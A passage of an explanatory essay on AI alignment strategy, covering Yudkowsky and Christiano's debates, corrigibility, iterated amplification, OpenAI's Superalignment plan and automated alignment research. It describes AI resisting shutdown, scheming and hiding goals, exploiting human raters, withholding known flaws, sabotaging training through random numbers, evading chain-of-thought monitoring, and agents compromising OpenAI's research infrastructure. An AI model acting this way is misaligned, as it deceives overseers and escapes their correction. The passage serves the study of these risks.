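He gave two examples of how prediction could fail. In the first, a person looks into ten barrels that the AI can't see into. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The mistake seems absurd to the person, though it was reasonable given what the AI had seen. In the second, a person raises a vital objection about once in every hundred rounds of instructions. The best prediction for any single round is that the person won't raise it, so an AI that always acts on the most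 likely answer will never take the objection into account, which is disastrous over a hundred rounds.

Yudkowsky also feared that an AI searching for plans that people would approve would find a deadly one that they approved by mistake. Christiano did not claim to have solved that problem. He wanted to show that if someone can build a safe genie, there is a clear path to removing most of the human involvement, and he described this as one step of a larger programme.

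Yudkowsky traced the disagreement to a difference in temperament. He compared aligning a smarter-than-human AI to building a space shuttle, where one seal at the wrong temperature destroys the vehicle. He thought Christiano did not share his sense that small flaws add up to death. Christiano attributed the disagreement mainly to different approaches to research.

AI companies have since adopted something like the pseudo-genie's arrangement for training, with a network that predicts people's preferences replacing most of the human judges, and have found it practical, as Christiano expected. This doesn't settle the argument, because a model whose answers get high scores is not yet an AI that makes long-term decisions with predicted consent. In 2022, Yudkowsky objected that human judges make regular, predictable errors, which an AI learns and can exploit when it aims for high ratings.

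### Who gives the orders

A task AGI does what its operators tell it to, and one able to carry out a pivotal act could also make those operators extremely powerful. Arbital calls this the obvious disadvantage of a task AGI. Its operators face temptation every time they use the system, whereas the builders of a sovereign face it mostly during development, when they may not yet have any special power.

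In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs to make a large change of course, but he does not think that one person, institution or AI should try to bring it about in a single act. He argues that an institution's willingness to do this has harmful side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act from happening. Involving more people takes more coordination, but it may avoid the most extreme risks.

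Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI's strategy since 2004, did so again in late 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He objected to MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI, which would at some point have given a small group power over everyone. He argued that most of the world would not have trusted any such group if people had known about it. He also argued that a small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would either never have launched the system or launched it recklessly. Both objections apply equally to a task AGI powerful enough for a pivotal act.

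Defenders of the idea deny that a pivotal act has to involve conquest. Bensinger said that the acts he usually had in mind did not physically interfere with anyone. An AI would help people make fast copies of human minds, and the copies would then build an AI that follows CEV. This works only if the project is far enough ahead that nobody else builds a dangerous AI first. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, which defends the concept, concedes that every known pivotal act ends in "some powerful controlling structure". Defenders also reply that an international project would have dangerously powerful staff too. That is true, but outsiders would at least have some say in who they were.

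### Between the seed AI and the research assistant

MIRI (2017) described the most likely way it could see things going well, in which a careful project with a technical lead would build a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger. The AI would carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks, and people would then have a stable period to work out what a good long-term future looks like. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself.

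The AI in this picture begins below superintelligence in many respects, but to copy brains or disable every advanced chip, it has to be better than people at the relevant engineering. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. So a task AGI could describe its plans, but its operators could not rely on checking them, whereas researchers hope to check the work of a model at their own level.

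A limited-task AI needs to want far less than a seed AI did. It has to complete its task, leave most other things alone and accept correction. Getting an AI to accept correction proved difficult. An AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to cause it, but did not find one. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that neither a CEV sovereign nor a corrigible AGI was workable on a first try, though he considered the corrigible AGI less hopeless.

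MIRI also expected developers to need a detailed account of what all the important computation in their system was doing. Deep learning doesn't provide one, and its opacity was one of the reasons for lowering the target.

People can survive mistakes made with weaker systems and learn from them. But the pivotal act requires a level of capability at which failure could kill everyone, and the team cannot practise it repeatedly. By 2022, Yudkowsky's standard for success had become very low. He said he would accept an AGI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

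People would do the remaining alignment work, since the task AGI is meant to give them time by stopping other projects. The fifty copied researchers come closest to the later plan, because they are fast minds running on computers and working on alignment. An accurate copy of a human researcher would have human values. A trained model can be made without a brain scanner, but its developers may have to find out what its values are. Unlike a pivotal act, the model's research would not by itself stop another company from building something dangerous in the meantime.

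## Bootstrapping from one aligned system to the next

Much of the thinking behind the research-assistant plan comes from Paul Christiano. By the time he argued with Yudkowsky about genies, he was already looking for a way for people to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. He concluded that they could do it in steps, using a system they can trust to help them supervise a slightly more capable one, which then helps them supervise the next.

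### An agent that acts on approval

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano warned that if machines as smart as people pursue their own goals, those goals may shape the future as much as human goals do. He proposed an AI, Arthur, that chooses each action by how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate it. If Hugh owned a shop and Arthur's goal were to raise its profits, Arthur's best move might be to lie to a supplier. An approval-directed Arthur would expect Hugh to rate the lie badly, so it would negotiate honestly.

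A rough understanding of Hugh is enough for Arthur to avoid the worst mistakes, as Christiano argued in Arbital's *Act based agents* and in his exchange with Yudkowsky about genies. But Arthur's actions can only be as good as Hugh's ratings, and Hugh can't sensibly rate a plan he doesn't understand.

In December 2014 Christiano suggested bootstrapping as a way around this. By thinking for a long time, a person can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself, and with that agent's help he can oversee one slightly smarter still. So while Hugh rates one of Arthur's actions, he can question another copy of Arthur, which he also oversees with Arthur's help. As with the pseudo-genie, Hugh only has to provide ratings occasionally, because the system can predict the rest.

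### Starting from the AI that people know how to build

MIRI's early methods depended on understanding an AI's goals and code. In November 2016 Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for an AI that nobody understands in that way. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that developers would build "prosaic AGI", which could replicate human behaviour using existing learning methods and a great deal of computing power, without new ideas about how intelligence works. Today's language models are close to what he described.

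To show the danger, he imagined shareholders who use reinforcement learning to create a company that runs itself and maximises its profit. It might make better products than its human competitors, but also extort people and manipulate governments. The shareholders could collect the profits only while they kept control of its computers. Nobody knew how to train such a system to do what the shareholders really wanted, because reinforcement learning needs a score that is easy to calculate.

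People could hold such systems back, but anyone who didn't would gain an advantage. Christiano therefore wanted an aligned AI that could compete with an unaligned one. Some researchers at MIRI thought this was probably infeasible for prosaic AGI. He replied that it is very hard to show that no solution exists. Strong evidence of infeasibility would also be useful, because countries would then know they had to coordinate and couldn't count on solving alignment after the AI arrived.

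### How iterated amplification works

Bootstrapping began as an idea about oversight and became an algorithm at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the fact that training needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a photograph shows a cat. But a single person can't reliably judge the design of a city's transit system, and its results take about ten years to come in.

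Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the splitting.
4. The improved model returns to the first step, where its copies can now handle harder sub-questions.

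Researchers call the first two steps amplification, because a person with several copies of the model can do more than the model alone. They call the third step distillation. At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone, and the model learns to copy the person's simplest answers.

Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. The person splits it into ten questions about cost, reliability, the neighbourhoods each design would serve and so on, then splits each of those into ten, and each of the results into ten more. Answering them all takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls. If each call took someone a quarter of an hour, the answer would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. With six levels of splitting, it would take 1,111,111 calls, or about 139 working years.

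Training avoids this growth because each round adds only one level. In the first round, the model learns to answer the smallest questions. In the second, the person splits a slightly larger question into ten of those, and the model learns to answer the larger one in a single call. The fourth round reaches the question about the two designs. Answering it takes eleven calls, one by the person and ten by copies of the model, but after training the model can answer it in one. If all goes well, the model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would have concluded, although it may reach its answer in a completely different way.

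The person applies their values when combining the answers, for example in deciding how much disruption during construction is worth a faster journey. Because people are slow, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its look-ahead procedure in a similar way, but the rules of Go determined who won. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person puts the pieces together.

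### The experiments of 2018 and what followed

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small puzzles. In place of the person, a short hand-written program split the questions by a fixed rule.

| Puzzle | How the program split a question | Examples of splitting used |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of up to 63 steps through a shuffled list of 64 items | Go about half the way, then the same distance again | 7,000 |
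| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point closer to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function's values over every code that fits a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

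With iterated amplification, a model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, even though it was given no correct answers to questions that needed splitting. The comparison model needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question. It used about twice as much computation per question.

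These older results tested only part of the idea. They show that training can stay stable while the model learns from a target that changes as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They thought it likely, because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. The copies also have no career concerns or office politics, unlike the members of a human team.

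In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI said it planned to bring in real people and was working on more realistic problems. Ought, a research organisation, began collecting evidence on how well people can break up tasks. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on models that learn from rewards they give themselves, still cites the 2018 experiments. But *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post, looks back on iterated amplification as part of Christiano's work in the 2010s.

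The broader idea has lasted better than the algorithm. AI systems now do much of the grading when other AI systems are trained. Leike, who worked with Christiano in 2017 on learning from human preferences, later based a company plan on the handover from one model to the next.

### Why a roughly corrigible AI might correct itself

Bootstrapping depends on what each system passes on to the next. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano argued that a system that roughly wants people to correct it will help fix its own faults and its successor's. He used "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix any mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control of their resources.

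Most agents would prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so an AI with a slightly wrong picture of what its overseer wants would pass the error on to its successors. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want that approximation to improve.

For example, suppose an AI has four false beliefs about what its overseer wants, and each new generation adds one. If nothing removes them, the tenth successor will have 14. If each generation first helps people find and remove half of the existing ones, the average number falls to 3, then 2.5, and settles near 2.

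Christiano compared the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip leads to a fall. He thought corrigible systems were more like walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who come back down if they stray a little way up the side. Borrowing a term from mathematics, he called corrigibility a broad "basin of attraction".

The AI has to want correction for the right reason. An AI that shares most of its overseer's long-term values might accept correction only because that usually serves those values. It would then have a reason to resist wherever it disagreed with its overseer, even slightly. Christiano wanted an AI that switches off because its overseer prefers it to, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design treats a correction as evidence about what its goals should be.

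The claim holds only if repairs outpace new faults and no fault makes the system unwilling to accept repair. One commenter pictured a space probe that engineers can reprogram only by radio. They can fix almost any mistake in its software except one that stops it from receiving signals. Christiano accepted that some small changes to a mind would similarly prevent further repair, and said that the task was to build systems in which such changes are unlikely.

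He also set aside the problem that an AI that has learned to be corrigible may stop being so in situations unlike its training. He granted that corrigibility itself gives no adequate protection against this. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it on them. He described the whole argument as "not at all formal".

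Another critic suspected that the broad basin contains AIs that only seem corrigible, such as one that devotes 99% of its thinking to behaving well and 1% to working out whether anyone is testing it. Christiano answered that such an AI isn't in the basin. His argument deals with gradual decay, so developers still have the separate problem of detecting a hidden plan. Training also can't simply penalise each small loss of corrigibility, because nobody can directly measure an AI's motives.

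Yudkowsky doubted that deference would survive as an AI became more intelligent. He compared keeping an AI deferential to keeping it convinced that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 times 17). A very intelligent mind could perhaps be built to hold that belief, but nearly everything else it learned would conflict with it, and he didn't expect training on human examples to produce such a mind. Christiano said that his plan did not rely on corrigibility generalizing to new situations, because developers would keep training the model on the situations it met. He was more concerned with how much larger a model must be to do its job and also behave corrigibly on every input.

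### Can safe pieces make a safe whole?

In May 2018 MIRI published a long criticism of iterated amplification by Yudkowsky, together with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky began from the point that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He pictured a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day on a fragment of a problem without knowing the overall plan. He named this bureaucracy after the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for producing Chinese sentences. The sentences may order a meal, but the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order. In the same way, well-meaning people in the bureaucracy can't steer a plan they don't understand.

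A summary of the scheme that Christiano endorsed gives a more ordinary example. One group of agents wants to raise YouTube's revenue, decides that more views would help, and asks a second group to increase them. The second group doesn't know what the views are for and raises the number by counting each one three times, so the result is useless even though every agent did its job.

Christiano replied that he was not claiming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search together, which would put people "back to square one".

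Yudkowsky also doubted that combining the agents would produce much intelligence. He imagined agents who begin with arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and then stop. He couldn't see how a relay of them would invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus, unless they were operating a program they didn't understand. Christiano thought that people above some threshold of intelligence could reach good enough answers given enough time. The endorsed summary includes a guess that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years. Distillation would have to compress all that thinking into something a computer can run. Christiano hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

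In a later comment, Yudkowsky compared the plan to making an aeroplane by building birds and tying them together. He argued that someone who understands aerodynamics well enough can build the aeroplane directly, and the birds won't help someone who doesn't. Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying an AI would also give a safe AI without distillation, though it would need a great deal of computing power. He compared this to AlphaGo Zero, which needed a search method that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power before training could make it fast. Amplification is therefore hard, but distillation is still useful because it reduces the computation needed.

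### Errors that grow with each round

Suppose an answer is right only if all ten of its sub-answers are right, and the model gets the smallest questions right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, accuracy falls to 90% at the next level up, 37% at the one above that, and 0.004% at the top. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their experiments. The model was always somewhat less accurate than the person-like program working with copies of the model, and that combination was slightly less accurate on each deeper level of question.

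They kept the losses small by continuing to train at every level and moving to larger puzzles only once the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Splitting a problem can also include checks. For the network puzzle, the program compared two possible routes, kept the shorter one, and answered with a question mark if the pieces didn't fit. But checks and majority votes work best when mistakes are independent, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

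Yudkowsky was more worried about errors that a checker would never notice. If someone trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, it is easy to test whether a program solves the cube but much harder to tell whether it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would do only what the person would do. Yudkowsky called imitation the most interesting idea in the scheme, but he expected perfect imitation to require more intelligence than the person has, just as a Go program that plays exactly like a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him. An imperfect imitation that fools observers could differ from the person in any way they can't detect.

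Christiano agreed that developers couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He wanted imitations whose errors make them less capable but not malicious, and he proposed two safeguards. The first, which he called informed oversight, has a smarter system examine an agent's actions with some access to its internal reasoning. The overseer can be smarter because it consists of many copies of the previous agent working together, while the new agent is only somewhat better than one copy. The second is a search for situations in which the agent would fail badly. An overseer that misses 10% of the time can still be useful, since developers can repeat the search many times.

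They also disagreed about where the chain could start. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to imitate even a person of below-average intelligence for a day would already be powerful enough to deceive its makers. He also thought gradient descent would not make this first system trustworthy, so nothing built on it would be trustworthy either. METR has since found that models can complete some tasks that take a person longer than a day, and developers have caught and removed a good deal of bad behaviour in such models. This is only limited evidence that people can work with such a starting point, because these models are far from exact imitations of people and nobody knows how many faults developers missed.

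The amount of computation mattered as well. One early version of the scheme compared the predictions of a million models to expose dishonest ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would leave a method "almost totally doomed", because less careful developers would get ahead. By that standard, the doubled computation in the 2018 experiments was acceptable, though the increase would probably be larger on real tasks.

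Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would not produce a powerful aligned AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because few proposals addressed any real difficulty directly. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties on Yudkowsky's list but thought that other approaches faced them too, and he regarded work on tiling agents as a way of putting off the hard part. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone persuaded him that either informed oversight or reliable behaviour in the worst case was impossible.

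## The plan to build an automated alignment researcher

Iterated amplification relied on a person to split questions and combine the answers. Jan Leike wanted AI to do more of the work. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), he, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu planned to train models on human feedback, then train models to help people judge AI work, and eventually train models to do alignment research. They suspected that a method that could align AI at any level of ability would be very hard to find, so they aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than they could.

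Their early results with human feedback had encouraged them. OpenAI had used it to further train its language model GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a model 100 times larger without this training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and sometimes made false statements, and its makers did not expect human feedback alone to align a general AI.

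Leike had once looked for a single solution to the whole alignment problem. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post from late 2022, he explained that language models had changed his mind. He now wanted a "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. For alignment, this meant an AI that could make more progress on the problem than people can.

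He thought this AI would be easier to align than one that acts in the world like a chief executive. It would not need to know much about biology or society, and developers could damage those parts of its knowledge. It could do without the internet and a lasting memory, and its tasks could be short enough that it never pursued a long-term goal. Unlike Christiano's methods, it could also be slow and expensive, because it would not compete with commercial AI and the alternative was to hire more people.

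### Superalignment

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, announced a team to carry out the plan. They set themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within the decade. They would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. To succeed, they would also have to convince other researchers that they had solved the problem.

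Under the schedule Leike described to Filan, the team would know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher. It would mostly finish building the researcher by mid-2026, leaving a year for it to work on superintelligence. The team had about 20 people and probably would never exceed 100, because most of its growth would come from AI. It had already tried to get useful research out of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found that the model wasn't smart enough.

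Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually work, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of meeting the harder goal of succeeding within four years.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which covered the chips it could already use and those it had ordered. This amount was fixed, so its share would shrink as OpenAI's total grew. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of it three years later. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised a listener's question about this, Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which had been far lower. He was confident the team could get more computing power if it had a good plan for using it.

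Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it did not get even the amount it had been promised. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike took the plan to Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

### Why use AI to align AI?

Leike told Wiblin that perhaps nobody alive today could work out how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He argued that aligning only the next model is easier, and that if human researchers can do it, an AI as smart as they are can too.

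The plan works only if each model's skill at alignment keeps up with the difficulty of aligning the next one, and nobody has shown that it will. Leike, Schulman and Wu had themselves warned that a sudden jump in AI ability could make many of the lessons from earlier models useless. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed OpenAI's commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

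The plan also depends on research being easier to judge than to produce. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess work without redoing it. As evidence that this holds for research, Leike cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept 77% of the papers.

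That figure is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepts. Reviewers do better than chance, but they miss a lot in 12 hours of reading.

Leike accepted that work written to mislead is harder to judge. An AI could plant a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the code. Reviewers who fear sabotage also can't simply run the code to see what happens. Rewriting a program might sometimes be easier than finding the flaw in it.

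He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, people would be stuck even without AI, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts human research and rejects all AI research. But human researchers seldom try to sabotage each other's work, so they can get by with checks that would fail against a hostile AI.

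AI labour is also easier to scale than human labour, because a company can buy more chips, but it takes years to train more alignment researchers. If AI does 99% of the work, the same number of people can get up to 100 times as much done, and at 99.9% the limit is 1,000 times. Leike imagined automated researchers that do thousands of years of work every week. Even one thousand years a week would match 52,000 people working at normal speed.

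These gains require AI to take over nearly everything, including the choice of what to work on. Leike thought choosing better projects could make alignment research much more effective even if AI did none of the experiments, but it was also the part of the job he would least like to give to a model he didn't trust. If people keep that choice for themselves, they limit how much the rest can speed up.

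Finally, Leike thought human researchers might be too slow. He told Filan that a fast takeoff was reasonably likely, and that automated researchers would be a good way to keep up with one. Critics replied that the same AI could speed up the research that makes models more capable, since most daily work in alignment is ordinary machine learning. Leike answered that companies would automate machine learning anyway, and that alignment might gain more from automation because fewer people worked on it.

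He also expected automation to let companies move effort to alignment whenever their methods fell short, because they could reassign chips more easily than people. What happened to his own team suggests that a company may be able to do this and still choose not to. Companies can also move chips back into other capabilities work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model GPT-6 Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

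### Does the researcher have to be aligned first?

An AI that does original alignment research has to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems deceive people. It might therefore be as dangerous as the systems it is meant to help align. Leike, Schulman and Wu listed this among the limits of their plan in 2022. If the least capable model that can help with alignment research is too dangerous, they wrote, people won't get much help from AI. Filan asked Leike what problems would be left for the automated researcher to solve once people had aligned it.

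Leike replied that aligning a superintelligence would be much harder. The automated researcher needs to be trustworthy only on alignment work, whereas a superintelligence could do almost anything, and people would need much stronger evidence that it was safe. He also thought that useful skills might appear before dangerous ones. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's usefulness to them with its ability to lie or escape.

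Leike did not think the automated researcher needed long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. Filan objected that a researcher can't choose a good next experiment without thinking about the whole project. Leike suggested describing the project in the model's instructions and having people score each suggestion as the model made it. Training would then never reward a plan for how it turned out years later. This might make the model less capable, but he was willing to accept that.

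Researchers at MIRI doubted that such a limited system could do the job. They thought good alignment research requires planning creatively towards goals, and that a researcher who can't do this will overlook how a dangerous AI would seek power. Leike's counterexample was a theorem prover. It would help with any alignment work based on mathematics, and a simple checker could confirm every proof. AI systems can now write such proofs, but a theorem prover can't determine which theorem would make an AI safe.

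By 2026 AI companies had given up much of the isolation that Leike described. OpenAI's research agents write and run code, and can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In July 2026, agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. An AI that only reads and writes text would have been easier to contain, but developers have found agents more useful. These agents did a great deal of research before they could have escaped human control for good, which is some evidence for Leike's claim about the order in which skills appear.

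The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the conditions for the plan more fully in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). People have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, and to avoid or detect scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while it pursues other aims. They also need enough time and computing power to use the automated researcher before much more dangerous systems arrive. Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could meet these conditions.

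Carlsmith expected some kinds of research to be harder to judge than others. Researchers can repeat an experiment that tests whether a method catches lying models, but an argument about how a superintelligence would behave is much harder to check because nobody can test it. He suggested starting with automated experiments and using them to improve people's ability to judge the arguments.

### Ways of checking the researcher

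Superalignment combined several methods because a model that only pretends to want to help will behave the same as one that really does while people are watching. Leike separated training methods from testing methods because a model trained against every test could learn to pass without being trustworthy.

Scalable oversight could be used for training. When a person has to judge a long program written by a model, a second model can point out possible bugs, so the person only has to check whether each one is real. To measure whether this helps, researchers take a good answer, add a subtle flaw and show a person either the original or the flawed version at random, with or without the second model's comments. In one of OpenAI's experiments before 2023, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries with such help.

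The second model might notice a flaw and not mention it. To test for this, OpenAI trained one copy of a model to tell good answers from flawed ones and had another copy write criticism. If the first copy identifies 90 out of 100 flawed answers and the second describes the flaw in 70, the model has information about at least 20 flaws that it doesn't report. Leike called this the discriminator–critique gap. He found it surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew.

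Filan worried that training could produce an assistant whose criticism sounds good to people but is wrong, and that people would then use it to train the next one. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out. He proposed measuring it by deliberately training a model to deceive and seeing whether the oversight caught it.

The team also wanted to find signs of deception inside a model. In a 2023 OpenAI experiment, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responded to, and another automatic step scored the explanations. The approach could cover every neuron, which people could never do by hand, but most of the explanations were poor. A neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas, and one idea is often spread over many neurons. Leike thought researchers might solve alignment without understanding models from the inside, but that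 it would be crazy not to try to understand them.

For the deliberate tests, developers would train a model to pursue a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase, and to hide that goal. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into a building and shake the owner's hand. Methods that found the hidden goal only when the model lied badly would not be good enough to catch a consistent liar. Leike did not want to train a model to escape, because it might succeed.

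### Learning from a weaker teacher

People will not be able to check everything a capable model does, so the team also needed to know how the model behaves on unchecked work. In late 2022 Leike wanted to avoid relying on a model's behavior on such work, because developers who did so would be "flying blind". By the following summer he thought researchers might be able to study it, and Collin Burns was leading a group at OpenAI working on the question.

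They could not test how people would supervise a superhuman AI because none existed, so they used a small model to supervise a larger one. Leike explained to Wiblin that the small model stands in for the human and makes mistakes that the larger model could avoid. If the larger model only copies the small one, it will repeat those mistakes, but it may do better if it uses what it has already learned to infer what the small model was meant to teach.

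Burns and colleagues published their results in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the larger model with another copy of it trained on correct answers. Suppose the small model scores 60% and the larger model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the larger model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

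GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. The researchers then changed the training so that GPT-4 could stick to an answer it was confident of when the teacher disagreed. With this change, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In the invented example above, that would be a score of 84%.

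These results showed that a strong model can outperform the weak model that teaches it. They were much weaker on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where the simple method recovered little of the gap. The researchers also pointed out two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data probably included human discussions of many of the tasks, but no text shows how to do things that people can't do. A superhuman model might also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, because it would have learned from so much human writing.

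The experiment also assumed that the student had no reason to hide what it knew. A deceptive model might give correct answers only to the questions people can check.

### Who adopted the plan

In 2023 Leike didn't think other companies put the same emphasis on building an automated alignment researcher, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on many of the same methods. Anthropic took up the goal more openly. In a 2024 essay, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher there, described the stage when AI systems would "do our homework" on safety. The company published its first work on automated alignment researchers in 2026, after Leike joined. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety makes "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI, central to that approach, but sets no date for an automated researcher.

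OpenAI did set dates for automating AI research in general. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The 2028 system would handle whole research projects by itself.

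On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an automated intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now expects to have the automated researcher by March 2028.

| What OpenAI measured | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Work by agents for each day of human work in the research organisation | 3.1 eight-hour days by mid-August |
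| Daily spending on agents by the median researcher | More than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers |
| Daily spending at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention | More than half |
| High-level planning as a share of what agents write | Minimal |

The first row counts the hours that agents run rather than what they achieve, so it does not mean that research goes four times as fast. The last two rows describe an assistant that still depends on people to decide what to do. In 2023 Leike planned to have the alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI reached a lower target slightly later.

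The purpose had also changed. Leike told Wiblin that building a good machine learning researcher wasn't his team's job. He expected others to do that while his team worked out how to make it trustworthy. OpenAI now plans to build an automated AI researcher that can also work on alignment. The company does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned models, and does not assume that safety research will keep up with capabilities.

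Pachocki has argued that the need to build defences is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. He also wrote that no company has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called his argument circular because he would meet the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. A company could avoid this circularity by using its current models for alignment research while delaying the next ones, but only if the current models are good enough to make real progress.

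Pachocki also warned that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, is becoming a less reliable way for developers to check for bad intentions. GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes there, and some models can now complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. This makes Carlsmith's conditions harder to meet, because people can't tell as easily whether a model is scheming. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far companies can trust their monitoring.

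### Sutskever's direct route

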